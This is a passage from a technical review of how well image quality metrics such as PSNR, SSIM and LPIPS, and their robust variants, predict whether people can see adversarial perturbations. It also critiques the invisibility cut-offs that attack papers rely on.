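| LPIPS (AlexNet) | 92% | 64% | 78% | 82% |
| LPIPS (VGG) | 90% | 77% | 88% | 66% |
| DISTS | 91% | 27% | 21% | 67% |
| WaDIQaM | 83% | 87% | 100% | 31% |

PSNR wasn't tested separately, but the L2 row applies to it too. FGSM and PGD use only the sign of the gradient at each pixel, which is the same for L2 and PSNR because they always rank images alike.

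LPIPS is more accurate than L2 before the attack but less accurate after it. With AlexNet, it kept its correct ranking after PGD on only 20% of all the triplets, compared with 61% for L2 and 38% for SSIM. DISTS, which compares structure and texture in deep network features, did so on 72%. A metric that uses deep features can therefore be less fragile than LPIPS, at least against PGD.

The flip rates depend heavily on how different the two distorted images are. Ghildyal and Liu repeated the PGD attack on two other collections. On 256-by-256 pairs from the PieAPP test set with a clear human favourite, the attack flipped L2 on 6% of pairs, SSIM on 37% and LPIPS on 73%. On 768-by-768 images from a compression contest, the rates were 80%, 98% and nearly 100%.

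### Whether the changes were invisible

Ghildyal and Liu measured the pixel error and inspected the images themselves, but did not run a new test with people. The PGD images that flipped AlexNet LPIPS had a mean PSNR of 46.8 dB, higher than the 36 to 42 dB at which Sen and colleagues' participants noticed FGSM and PGD perturbations. The comparison is rough because Sen and colleagues used much larger photographs.

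The case for invisibility is weakest for the one-pixel attack. In the paper's example, the root mean squared error over the patch is 1.38 grey levels. If all of that error comes from one pixel, that pixel changed by about 88 levels in each colour, which could be easy to spot on a smooth background.

The main result doesn't require the perturbation to be completely invisible, however. All five raters had agreed on which version was closer to the reference, and seeing a faint perturbation would rarely change their minds.

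### Flips that carry over to other metrics

An attacker may not know which metric someone will use. To test this case, Ghildyal and Liu attacked AlexNet LPIPS with stAdv, which shifts pixels slightly, and removed images with large errors or visible changes. They then scored the remaining 2,726 triplets with other metrics. They also attacked the same triplets with 20 steps of PGD, and with both methods together. These are the shares of correctly ranked triplets that flipped:

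| Metric | stAdv | PGD | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | 4% | 8% | 12% |
| SSIM | 4% | 21% | 26% |
| DISTS | 6% | 24% | 33% |
| LPIPS (VGG) | 6% | 35% | 43% |
| E-LPIPS | 21% | 26% | 33% |

The most affected metric depended on the attack. VGG LPIPS had the highest flip rate under PGD alone and under PGD and stAdv together, but stAdv alone rarely flipped it. PIM, a metric trained on video frames without human ratings, had the highest rate under stAdv, at 31%. L2 was among the least affected metrics throughout. A shift-tolerant version of LPIPS flipped about as rarely as L2, even though it uses AlexNet like the attacked metric, so a shared network doesn't guarantee a high flip rate. PGD perturbations transferred much less on PieAPP images, flipping 11% of VGG LPIPS rankings and 0.4% of L2 rankings.

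*Pareto-Improving Adversarial Attacks with Primal-Dual Regularization* (2026) reports nine quality scores, partly because attackers can target any one of them. The transfer results support this precaution, since no attack on AlexNet LPIPS flipped more than 43% of another metric's correct rankings. L2's low flip rates make PSNR a reasonable second score alongside LPIPS.

### Why LPIPS is easier to move than PSNR

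An attack on a metric works because many tiny changes add up. Let $g_i$ be the rate at which the score changes with the $i$-th pixel value. If the attacker moves every value by $\epsilon$ in the harmful direction, the score changes by about $\epsilon\sum|g_i|$. The effects of random moves of the same size mostly cancel, so they typically change the score by only $\epsilon\sqrt{\sum g_i^2}$. When all the $g_i$ are of similar size, the attack changes the score $\sqrt{N}$ times as much as random moves do, where $N$ is the number of pixel values. A 64-by-64 colour patch has 12,288 values, so the factor is about 111.

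This reasoning applies to PSNR too, but simple geometry limits how far its score can move. Write RMSE for the root mean squared error, $r$ for the reference, $x$ for the distorted image and $v$ for the perturbation. Then

$$\text{RMSE}(r, x+v) \le \text{RMSE}(r, x) + \text{RMSE}(v, 0)$$

If no pixel value moves by more than 3.8 levels, the error can't grow by more than 3.8 levels. PGD could therefore flip L2's ranking only on triplets where the two versions already had nearly equal errors. LPIPS has no comparably tight limit, because its network was trained to classify pictures, and that training did not keep its features stable under small directed changes.

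Kettunen, Härkönen and Lehtinen (2019), in *E-LPIPS*, measured how uneven this sensitivity is. Close to a clean image $x_0$, the LPIPS distance is approximately

$$d(x_0, x_0+v) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,v^{\top}Hv$$

where the matrix $H$ describes how strongly the score reacts to each direction of change. For perturbations of equal L2 length, and so equal PSNR, the most sensitive direction raised LPIPS about 4,500 times as much as the average direction. On small images, it raised LPIPS about 100 million times as much as the least sensitive direction. For squared error, both ratios are exactly 1.

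### Overstated and understated changes

Because its sensitivity is uneven, LPIPS can give a large distance to a change people can't see, or a small distance to an obvious one. Kettunen and colleagues produced both errors on purpose.

An attack designed to make LPIPS overstate a change maximised the LPIPS distance while keeping the L2 change small. With VGG, the distance between an attacked image and its original was on average 3.1 times the distance between two different photographs in the collection.

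To produce the opposite error, they made a photograph more like an unrelated picture while keeping its LPIPS distance from the original no greater than that of a slightly noisy copy. The results were about 16 times as far from the original in L2 distance as the noisy copy, which means their PSNR was about 24 dB lower. The published examples look nothing like the original, despite their low LPIPS distance.

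Most demonstrations, including Ghildyal and Liu's main experiment, show a metric overstating how visible a change is. This error is harmless to someone who cites a low LPIPS as proof of stealth, since it only worsens the score of an attack that is hard to see. Understatement is the dangerous error, because it gives a conspicuous attack a score that suggests nobody will notice it.

In an appendix, Ghildyal and Liu also tested whether perturbations could make LPIPS understate an image's distance from the reference. They perturbed the version that LPIPS had scored as farther from the reference until LPIPS ranked it as closer. This worked on 60% of the triplets that AlexNet LPIPS had ranked correctly, with an average error of only 1.3 grey levels.

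An attack can produce misleading scores even if the attacker doesn't intend it to. Some attacks, such as PPGD and LPA, use LPIPS to limit the perturbation, and others could include it in the quantity they minimise. The optimiser will then favour changes that barely raise LPIPS, whether or not people can see them. A low LPIPS is therefore weak evidence that people won't notice the changes, and a score that wasn't used to make the images would be more convincing.

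### E-LPIPS and R-LPIPS

Kettunen and colleagues proposed E-LPIPS to make LPIPS harder to attack. It applies the same random shifts, flips, colour changes and shrinking to both images and averages the LPIPS distance over many transformed versions, so a perturbation has to work under all the transformations at once. It also uses more layers of the network, along with the pixel values.

On clean BAPPS images, E-LPIPS scored 69.2% against human choices, between VGG LPIPS (68.7%) and a version based on a smaller network, SqueezeNet (70.1%). The attack that had moved images 16 times as far away as the noisy copy moved them only 3 times as far against E-LPIPS, even though the attackers knew about the random transformations.

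Kettunen and colleagues did not report how well E-LPIPS matches human judgments on attacked images, but the transfer experiment gives a rough indication. After the PGD attack on AlexNet LPIPS, E-LPIPS ranked 66% of the 2,726 triplets correctly, compared with 55% for VGG LPIPS. After the stAdv attack, E-LPIPS ranked 71% correctly, compared with 80% for VGG LPIPS. E-LPIPS evidently does not help against every attack, although neither of these was aimed at it.

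R-LPIPS uses adversarial training instead. Ghazanfari and colleagues left the AlexNet network unchanged and retrained only the channel weights, using perturbed BAPPS images. Averaged over the six BAPPS categories, these are the scores against human choices when PGD perturbs one of the two distorted versions by up to 8/255:

| Metric | Clean | Attacked |
|---|---|---|
| LPIPS | 69.8% | 59.9% |
| R-LPIPS | 69.2% | 62.4% |

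The improvement is small, and the attack was probably weak. It left ordinary LPIPS's accuracy well above the 50% expected from guessing, whereas Ghildyal and Liu flipped 78% of LPIPS's correct rankings with less than half the budget, on triplets with a clear human favourite. Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, used a stronger attack on the reference image, which cut R-LPIPS's accuracy on BAPPS from 72.8% to 7.0% at a budget of 4/255.

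### Successors built on robust encoders

Croce and colleagues took a different route. They started from CLIP and DINO, large networks that turn an image into a list of numbers called an embedding, and measured similarity by how closely two embeddings align. In one version, they first fine-tuned the network $\phi$ to minimise

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon}\left\|\phi_{\text{orig}}(x)-\phi(x+\delta)\right\|_2^2$$

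so that even the worst perturbation $\delta$ within the budget would leave the embedding close to the one that the original network gives the clean image. The table shows their results at 4/255. NIGHTS is a newer set of human choices between pictures that differ in pose, layout or colour, and DreamSim and LipSim are earlier metrics trained on it.

| Metric | NIGHTS, clean | NIGHTS, attacked | BAPPS, clean | BAPPS, attacked |
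|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamSim | 96.2% | 0.5% | 73.1% | 0.0% |
| R-LPIPS | 71.6% | 16.2% | 72.8% | 7.0% |
| LipSim (most robust version) | 85.1% | 32.8% | 73.1% | 7.0% |
| Robust DINO | 90.9% | 72.2% | 74.4% | 23.7% |
| Robust CLIP, fine-tuned on NIGHTS | 95.3% | 85.6% | 74.9% | 30.2% |

Robust training also improved accuracy on clean images. Before any tuning on human choices, one CLIP network rose from 87.2% to 90.6% on NIGHTS and from 68.2% to 74.0% on BAPPS. NIGHTS mostly tests similarity in what pictures show. BAPPS is closer to the problem of faint perturbations, and the attack still reversed most of the correct choices on it.

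Gushchin, Vatolin and Antsiferova (2026) used human quality ratings in *BiRQA*. Their attacks add faint noise to an already distorted image to raise its quality score, which tests whether a metric understates the distortion. They trained metrics on a mix of attacked and clean images, and penalized any attacked image's score that fell outside the range set by clean images with similar human ratings. The table gives the metrics' rank correlations with human ratings in KADID-10k, a dataset of images with ordinary distortions, before and after the strongest of four attacks at 8/255.

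| Metric | Clean | Attacked |
|---|---|---|
| LPIPS | 0.893 | 0.239 |
| R-LPIPS | 0.858 | 0.266 |
| LPIPS with the new training | 0.860 | 0.532 |
| BiRQA with the new training | 0.941 | 0.597 |

This kind of robustness has a serious drawback for judging stealth. Croce and colleagues train the network to treat an image and its perturbed copy as the same, for any perturbation up to 4/255. Most participants in the bird-photograph survey could spot perturbations of that size. A metric that is insensitive to them is useful for finding copies of a banned picture, but it may understate the changes that an attack paper needs to measure.

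R-LPIPS may give low scores to changes that people can see. Ghazanfari and colleagues changed pixel values by up to 0.05, which pushed nearly all their test images above an LPIPS of 0.5, while R-LPIPS stayed very low. They count this as a success because they consider the changes nearly imperceptible. But if pixel values run from 0 to 1, a change of 0.05 is about 13 grey levels, which many people would probably notice.

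They also replaced the LPIPS limit in PPGD and LPA with an R-LPIPS limit of the same value, 0.5. The accuracy of a classifier trained against LPIPS-limited attacks fell from 26.6% to 4.3% under PPGD, and from 9.8% to 0.2% under LPA. The paper presents these as stronger attacks with invisible perturbations. But R-LPIPS gives lower scores to the same change, so a limit of 0.5 may allow bigger perturbations. Human ratings of the two sets of images would show whether the new perturbations are more visible.

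### A2SM under attack

A2SM, the metric that Liu and colleagues trained on their own ratings of attacked images, has the same weakness. They took images attacked with FGSM at five strengths and added a second FGSM perturbation of about 1.3 grey levels to raise the predicted stealth score towards its maximum of 1.

| Budget of the first perturbation (grey levels) | Smallest increase | Average increase | Largest increase |
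|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 0.002 | 0.090 | 0.167 |
| 2.6 | 0.117 | 0.183 | 0.297 |
| 5.1 | 0.139 | 0.197 | 0.269 |
| 10.2 | 0.111 | 0.165 | 0.251 |
| 20.4 | 0.048 | 0.089 | 0.154 |

One grade of annoyance covers 0.2 points on this scale. The FGSM image that observers found "annoying" in the earlier comparison with a shifted image had an A2SM score of 0.32. An average increase for its strength would raise that score to about 0.49, or "slightly annoying", although the image would look no better. PSNR could rise by at most about 1.2 dB, and only if the second perturbation cancelled part of the first at every pixel.

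This was a single-step attack, so a multi-step attack would probably raise the scores further. Liu and colleagues recommend using A2SM only to evaluate finished images and suggest traditional metrics for guiding an attack. The advice is sensible, but a reader has to trust that the attacker followed it.

### Whether attacks on classifiers also distort LPIPS

Most attack papers report LPIPS for images made to fool a classifier, not to fool LPIPS itself. These images could still distort the score, because LPIPS compares a classifier's internal activations, and an attack can't change a classifier's label without changing some of its activations. LPIPS would probably overstate the visible difference, since the attack pushes the activations for the original and perturbed images apart.

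Kettunen and colleagues give a reason to expect attacks on classifiers to have a limited effect on LPIPS. Such an attack only has to change the classifier's output, while a large LPIPS distance requires changes to the features in many layers. The attacked classifier is also usually a different network from the one inside LPIPS, so the perturbation has to also affect the LPIPS network.

The evidence is indirect and mixed. In the crowd study of seven attacks, LPIPS predicted average detection rates well, which would be unlikely if attacks on classifiers badly distorted its scores. But those attacks targeted classifiers trained to resist them, and attacks on ordinary classifiers may affect LPIPS differently. On the 10,586 rated attack images, learned metrics not trained on attacks ranged from much worse than PSNR to almost as good, so metrics that use deep features don't always do poorly.

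LPIPS may overstate the visible change in images made to fool detectors of AI-generated pictures. At a budget of 3, the images in *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* have a mean LPIPS of at least 0.24, compared with 0.09 for the *RAID* images at a budget of 8. If both budgets are in grey levels, PSNR can't fall below 38.6 dB in the first set but can fall to 30.1 dB in the second, so the smaller perturbation has the much larger LPIPS. This is weak evidence, because the two papers used different images and perhaps different networks for LPIPS.

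A direct test would compare each classifier attack with random noise of the same PSNR on the same photograph, with people rating how visible each is. If LPIPS is consistently higher for the attack when people rate the two equally visible, the attack has distorted the score. Repeating the test with attacks on AlexNet and VGG would show how much the distortion depends on whether the attack targets the same network that LPIPS uses.

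## Cut-off scores used to call a perturbation invisible

Most researchers who report PSNR, SSIM or LPIPS for an attack average the score over their images and conclude that people won't notice the perturbation. This conclusion needs a cut-off score, and researchers rarely explain where theirs comes from.

### The 4% rule for SSIM

One cut-off with a traceable origin appears in *Adversarial Embedding* (Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues, 2019), which presents a method for hiding secret messages in pictures. The method uses PGD to steer a classifier towards a sequence of labels that encodes the message. The pictures must look normal to keep the message secret. Ghamizi and colleagues state that people can't perceive a perturbation that lowers SSIM by less than 4%, and that they might begin to notice small perturbations when the drop is between 4% and 8%.

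The study they cite, *Image Quality Assessment Using the SSIM and the Just Noticeable Difference Paradigm* (Flynn, Ward and colleagues, 2013), was a web-based pilot with 30 unpaid volunteers. It used six greyscale photographs, at most 384 pixels on the longer side, each with ten levels of JPEG compression. Participants saw a compressed version beside the original, with no time limit, and clicked "Identical" or "Different". They were instructed to choose "Identical" if unsure.

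Flynn and colleagues set the threshold for each photograph at the point where at least half of the participants answered "Identical". The threshold was an SSIM of 0.96 for four photographs and 0.92 for the other two. The table shows how many people answered "Different".

| SSIM | Photograph with the fewest | Average of six | Photograph with the most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.92 | 39% | 64% | 88% |
| 0.94 | 32% | 53% | 77% |
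| 0.96 | 14% | 36% | 50% |
| 0.98 | 4% | 20% | 36% |
| 0.999 | 4% | 11% | 21% |

A 4% loss was far from invisible, since 36% of the answers at an SSIM of 0.96 were "Different". Some of these were probably false alarms, but the paper doesn't give the false-alarm rate, although participants also judged pairs of identical images. If the 11% of "Different" answers at an SSIM of 0.999 were all false alarms, about 28% of people really noticed the compression at 0.96. The chance that at least one of five independent viewers would notice it is then about 80%.

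The thresholds are also imprecise. Judging by the percentages, 24 to 28 people rated each photograph, once per level, so when 50% gave an answer, the true share could easily be 30% or 70%. On one landscape, the share answering "Identical" fell from 86% at an SSIM of 0.96 to 64% at 0.98, although the second version was closer to the original.

Ghamizi and colleagues applied the rule to 32 by 32 pixel colour pictures with adversarial noise, which are very different from compressed greyscale photographs. Their two sets of pictures lost an average of 6.0% and 9.0% of SSIM, so both fail the 4% rule. At similar losses in the compression study, more than half of the answers were "Different". Ghamizi and colleagues ran no test with people, but they still conclude that the pictures stay within an acceptable threshold of human perception, and they write in the abstract that the method passes unnoticed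 by humans.

They also call the perturbation three times less noticeable than JPEG compression at 75% quality, because its LPIPS distance was about a third as high. A third of the distance doesn't mean that a third as many people would notice. SSIM was almost the same for both.

### Scores close to their best possible values

Tran and colleagues are more cautious about interpreting scores. Across seven attacks on ImageNet photographs, average SSIM ranges from 0.962 to 1.000 and average LPIPS from 0.0001 to 0.041. They comment that values this close to the best possible do not imply much. They call the perturbations practically invisible because of how the example images look.

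Most of these scores follow from the attack budget and the image size. The L2 attacks had a budget of 0.25, with pixel values from 0 to 1. Spread over the 150,528 values of a 224-by-224 colour image, that budget gives a root mean squared error of 0.16 grey levels and a PSNR of about 63.8 dB, almost exactly what the paper reports. Saving the image in whole grey levels would erase much of a change that small. For the 32-by-32 CIFAR-10 images, the budget was twice as large and spread over 49 times fewer values, so PSNR was only 40.9 dB.

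Tran and colleagues attribute the low visibility of perturbations on ImageNet to the larger images. But they also halved the perturbation budgets there, so the comparison can't separate the effects of image size and budget.

The paper's CIFAR-10 results are a better test of a cut-off because some of the perturbations are easy to see. AutoAttack is a standard set of strong attacks, and MPA, the paper's own method, mixes several norms.

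| Attack | PSNR (dB) | SSIM | LPIPS | Appearance, according to Tran and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD with an L1 limit | 31.6 | 0.963 | 0.0073 | Obvious odd pixels |
| AutoAttack with an L1 limit | 31.0 | 0.958 | 0.0117 | Obvious odd pixels |
| MPA | 32.4 | 0.961 | 0.0074 | Clean |

An SSIM cut-off of 0.96 would accept the first attack, although the researchers describe its changes as obvious, and would reject the second by only 0.002. No SSIM cut-off accepts MPA and rejects both of the others. The researchers' descriptions favour their own method, so ratings from other people would be useful.

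An attacker can also aim for a cut-off directly. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *A Perceptual Distortion Reduction Framework*, add an SSIM target to an attack's objective. With a target of 0.98, one attack reached an average SSIM of 0.974, compared with 0.872 for the ordinary version at 8/255. LPIPS improved only from 0.255 to 0.228. The images would easily pass the 4% rule, but they are almost as distorted as before when measured by LPIPS. Yang and colleagues collected no human ratings to show which score is right.

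### Converting a budget to decibels

For noise that moves every pixel value up or down by the full budget, as FGSM does, PSNR follows directly from the budget. With $\epsilon$ on a scale from 0 to 1, the mean squared error is $\epsilon^2$, so

$$\text{PSNR} = -20\log_{10}\epsilon$$

| Budget | Grey levels | PSNR (dB) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 1.3 | 46.0 |
| 0.01 | 2.6 | 40.0 |
| 0.02 | 5.1 | 34.0 |
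| 8/255 (0.031) | 8.0 | 30.1 |
| 0.04 | 10.2 | 28.0 |
| 0.08 | 20.4 | 21.9 |

All of these budgets except 8/255 are the FGSM settings in APSD, the set of 10,586 rated attack images. The "annoying" FGSM image that Liu and colleagues print, rated 0.33 out of 1, had a budget of 0.04. Its PSNR is 28.35 dB, slightly above the 27.96 dB calculated for that budget. Rounding the budget from 10.2 pixel levels to 10 explains about half of the gap. Pixels already at black or white, which can change in only one direction, probably explain the rest.

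The FGSM images whose noise observers could hardly see mostly had the smallest budget, 0.005. The common budget of 8/255 is more than six times as large, and its PSNR is only 2.1 dB higher than at 0.04. Under APSD's viewing conditions, most people would therefore probably see FGSM noise at 8/255 on most photographs, and they might find it slightly annoying or worse on a photograph like the printed example. This estimate rests on that one example and on the budgets of the best-rated images. Averaging the ratings at each budget in the released dataset could improve it.

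For other attacks with an L-infinity limit, the formula gives only the lowest possible PSNR, because they may change some pixels by less than $\epsilon$. If the changes were spread evenly between $-\epsilon$ and $+\epsilon$, PSNR would be 4.8 dB above that minimum, or about 34.8 dB at $\epsilon = 8/255$.

SSIM and LPIPS also vary at a fixed budget. For three attacks at 8/255, Yang and colleagues report average SSIM values of 0.79, 0.87 and 0.88 and average LPIPS values from 0.21 to 0.27. The *RAID* images at the same budget have a similar SSIM but a much lower LPIPS (0.09).

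### Perturbations placed in busy texture

A cut-off can reject the less visible of two perturbations. In a photograph that is half smooth sky and half leaves, an attack that changes every pixel value by 4 grey levels gives a PSNR of 36.1 dB. An attack that changes only the leaves, by 8 levels, gives a PSNR of 33.1 dB. The second is probably harder to see because the leaves hide the noise, but a cut-off of 35 dB accepts only the first.

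SSIM allows for texture, as the flat and textured patches showed, and would rank these two attacks correctly, but human ratings suggest that the allowance isn't always enough. *Perception Improvement for Free* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2020) set a separate limit on the change to each pixel, based on a model of the smallest visible change. The limits are higher near edges and textures and in very dark areas. A second version limited the change to each frequency component instead.

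Ten volunteers rated 50 images from each attack. They saw each image beside its original for two seconds and graded the distortion from 1 (very disturbing) to 5 (almost imperceptible). The paper reports multiSim3, apparently a multi-scale version of SSIM, and FSIMc, which compares features such as edges.

| Attack | multiSim3 | FSIMc | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.862 | 0.762 | 1.79 |
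| Momentum method (MIM) | 0.905 | 0.815 | 2.12 |
| FGSM with texture-based limits | 0.896 | 0.814 | 2.88 |
| FGSM with frequency-based limits | 0.937 | 0.915 | 3.79 |

FGSM with texture-based limits scored slightly worse than MIM on both metrics, but people rated it 0.76 points higher. MIM would pass a multiSim3 cut-off of 0.90, while the attack that looked better would fail. But the volunteers rated the FGSM and MIM versions in separate series, and they may have rated the texture-based version higher because they compared it with plain FGSM, the worst-looking attack.

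Plain FGSM and MIM both had a budget of 14 grey levels, as did DIM, which people rated 2.15. Ratings at this budget differed by up to 0.36 points. Wang and colleagues matched the versions with special limits to the plain attacks by success rate rather than budget. This comparison makes sense for an attacker, who wants to know how bad an image must look to fool a given share of classifiers.

Neither new version was invisible. The texture-based version matched the success rate of plain FGSM only when the model's estimates of the smallest visible change were multiplied by 2.2. The frequency-based images received average ratings of 3.58 to 3.80 across three attacks, below the 4 that the scale defines as slight distortion, although Wang and colleagues describe them as almost imperceptible.

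### Perturbations placed in colour

Researchers sometimes cite the weaknesses of PSNR and SSIM to dismiss a bad score. *Anti-I2V* (Vu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) perturbs photographs of people so that video-generating models can't animate them convincingly. It first changes the green–red (a\*) and blue–yellow (b\*) values in CIELAB, a colour space that separates them from lightness (L\*), which this step leaves unchanged. It then perturbs the picture's low-frequency components. No red, green or blue value may change by more than 16 grey levels.

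Vu and colleagues' images average 0.80 for SSIM, the lowest of the six methods they compare, and 32.2 dB for PSNR, the second lowest. Their LPIPS is 0.200, in the middle of the group. They argue that PSNR and SSIM penalise colour changes that people find less noticeable. This is a reason to distrust the scores, but without human ratings, which they don't report, it doesn't show that the perturbation is hard to see.

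The argument is reasonable for fine colour noise. Randomly moving only the blue values up or down by 14 levels gives almost the same PSNR, about 30 dB, as moving all three colours together by 8. But blue's usual weight in calculating brightness is 0.114, so the blue noise changes brightness by only about 1.6 levels, compared with 8 for the grey noise. Human eyes resolve fine colour detail poorly, which is why JPEG files often store colour at a lower resolution than brightness.

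On a large, even patch, the comparison reverses. CIELAB is designed so that equal distances look about equally different. The distance between two colours is

$$\Delta E = \sqrt{(\Delta L^*)^2 + (\Delta a^*)^2 + (\Delta b^*)^2}$$

Starting from mid-grey, raising all three colours by 8 levels gives a distance of about 3.1, while raising only blue by 14 gives about 8.1. The blue change is now more noticeable, although PSNR still treats the two as equal. Liu and colleagues show something similar with a single pixel whose blue value differs by 19 levels, which they enlarge into a solid block to make the difference easier to see. A colour distance averaged over pixels must therefore account for the size of the coloured areas to predict visibility.

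The protected photographs' low scores may come mainly from changes in brightness and fine detail rather than colour. The frequency stage works on red, green and blue, so it can change brightness too. As printed, the algorithm also removes the photograph's own high frequencies before limiting the total change, which would blur fine detail. If the researchers computed SSIM on grey versions, as is common, a pure colour change would hardly lower the score, and a score of 0.80 would suggest that brightness had changed.

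The attack optimises a quantity that includes LPIPS, so LPIPS isn't an independent check here. The printed formula favours a larger LPIPS, though this could be a sign error. The PSNR of 32.2 dB corresponds to a typical change of 6.3 grey levels, which is between the FGSM budgets of 0.02 and 0.04 in APSD. But the APSD ratings are for fine noise, so they can't show how visible these coarser changes are.

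### Picture size, distance, screen and time

PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS depend only on the two image files, but visibility also depends on how people look at them. The most useful single number is the angle that one pixel covers in the viewer's eye. For a pixel of width $p$ at distance $D$, it is about

$$\theta = 3438\,\frac{p}{D}\ \text{arcminutes}$$

The finest possible pattern alternates from one pixel to the next, so one full cycle takes two pixels. Eyes are most sensitive to patterns of a few cycles per degree, and sensitivity drops steeply for finer ones. The table shows where the finest noise falls on this scale in four situations. The last row is for a 32-by-32 pixel picture enlarged twelve times, to about the size of the photographs in the compression study.

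| Situation | Pixel size (arcminutes) | Finest pattern (cycles per degree) |
|---|---|---|
| APSD monitor at 48 cm | 1.7 | 18 |
| Same monitor at 96 cm | 0.8 | 36 |
| Phone with 0.055 mm pixels at 30 cm | 0.6 | 48 |
| Small picture enlarged 12 times, monitor at 48 cm | 20 | 1.5 |

The same perturbed image could look clean on a phone and grainy on a monitor. Enlarging a small picture brings its noise into a range that eyes are sensitive to, which is a good reason not to apply a cut-off from 384-pixel photographs to 32-pixel pictures.

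Room lighting matters most in dark areas of an image. On a typical screen, raising a pixel from grey level 16 to 24 increases its light output by about 76%. If room reflections add light equal to 5% of the screen's white, the increase is only about 7%. Near mid-grey, an 8-level step increases the light by 14% without these reflections and 11% with them. Liu and colleagues measured the light falling on the screen and used four identical monitors, whereas participants in the compression study used their own.

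Time and access to the original also varied between the experiments:

| Study | Viewing time | Original image |
|---|---|---|
| Flynn and colleagues | No limit | Beside the compressed image |
| Liu and colleagues | 5 seconds | Beside the attacked image |
| Wang and colleagues | 2 seconds | Beside the attacked image |
| Laidlaw and colleagues | 1 second per image | Shown separately, with a quarter-second gap |
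| Bird-photograph survey | One image at a time | Not beside the attacked image |

Longer viewing should make a faint change easier to find, so a cut-off measured with one-second views may be too lenient for a moderator who studies a picture for a minute. A cut-off from unlimited side-by-side comparison would be too strict for someone scrolling past a picture they have never seen before.

### What to report beside the score

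A paper that claims people won't notice a perturbation should report who the viewers were, the size of the images on screen, the viewing distance, the time allowed, and whether viewers had the original or knew that some images were altered. It should also report the software settings used to compute the score and the spread of scores across individual images. An average SSIM of 0.97 can include several images at 0.85, and those few may be enough to reveal the attack.

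The claim also needs two rates measured with human viewers: how often they flag attacked images as altered, and how often they wrongly flag unaltered ones. If viewers wrongly flag 10% of unaltered images, about 280 independent answers on each kind of image would measure the difference between the rates to within about 5 percentage points. Repeated answers from the same people or about the same photographs add less information, so a real study would need more. If the two measured rates were equal, the researchers could say that the share of viewers who flag an attacked image is at most about 5 percentage points higher than the share who flag an unaltered one, for those pictures and viewing conditions.
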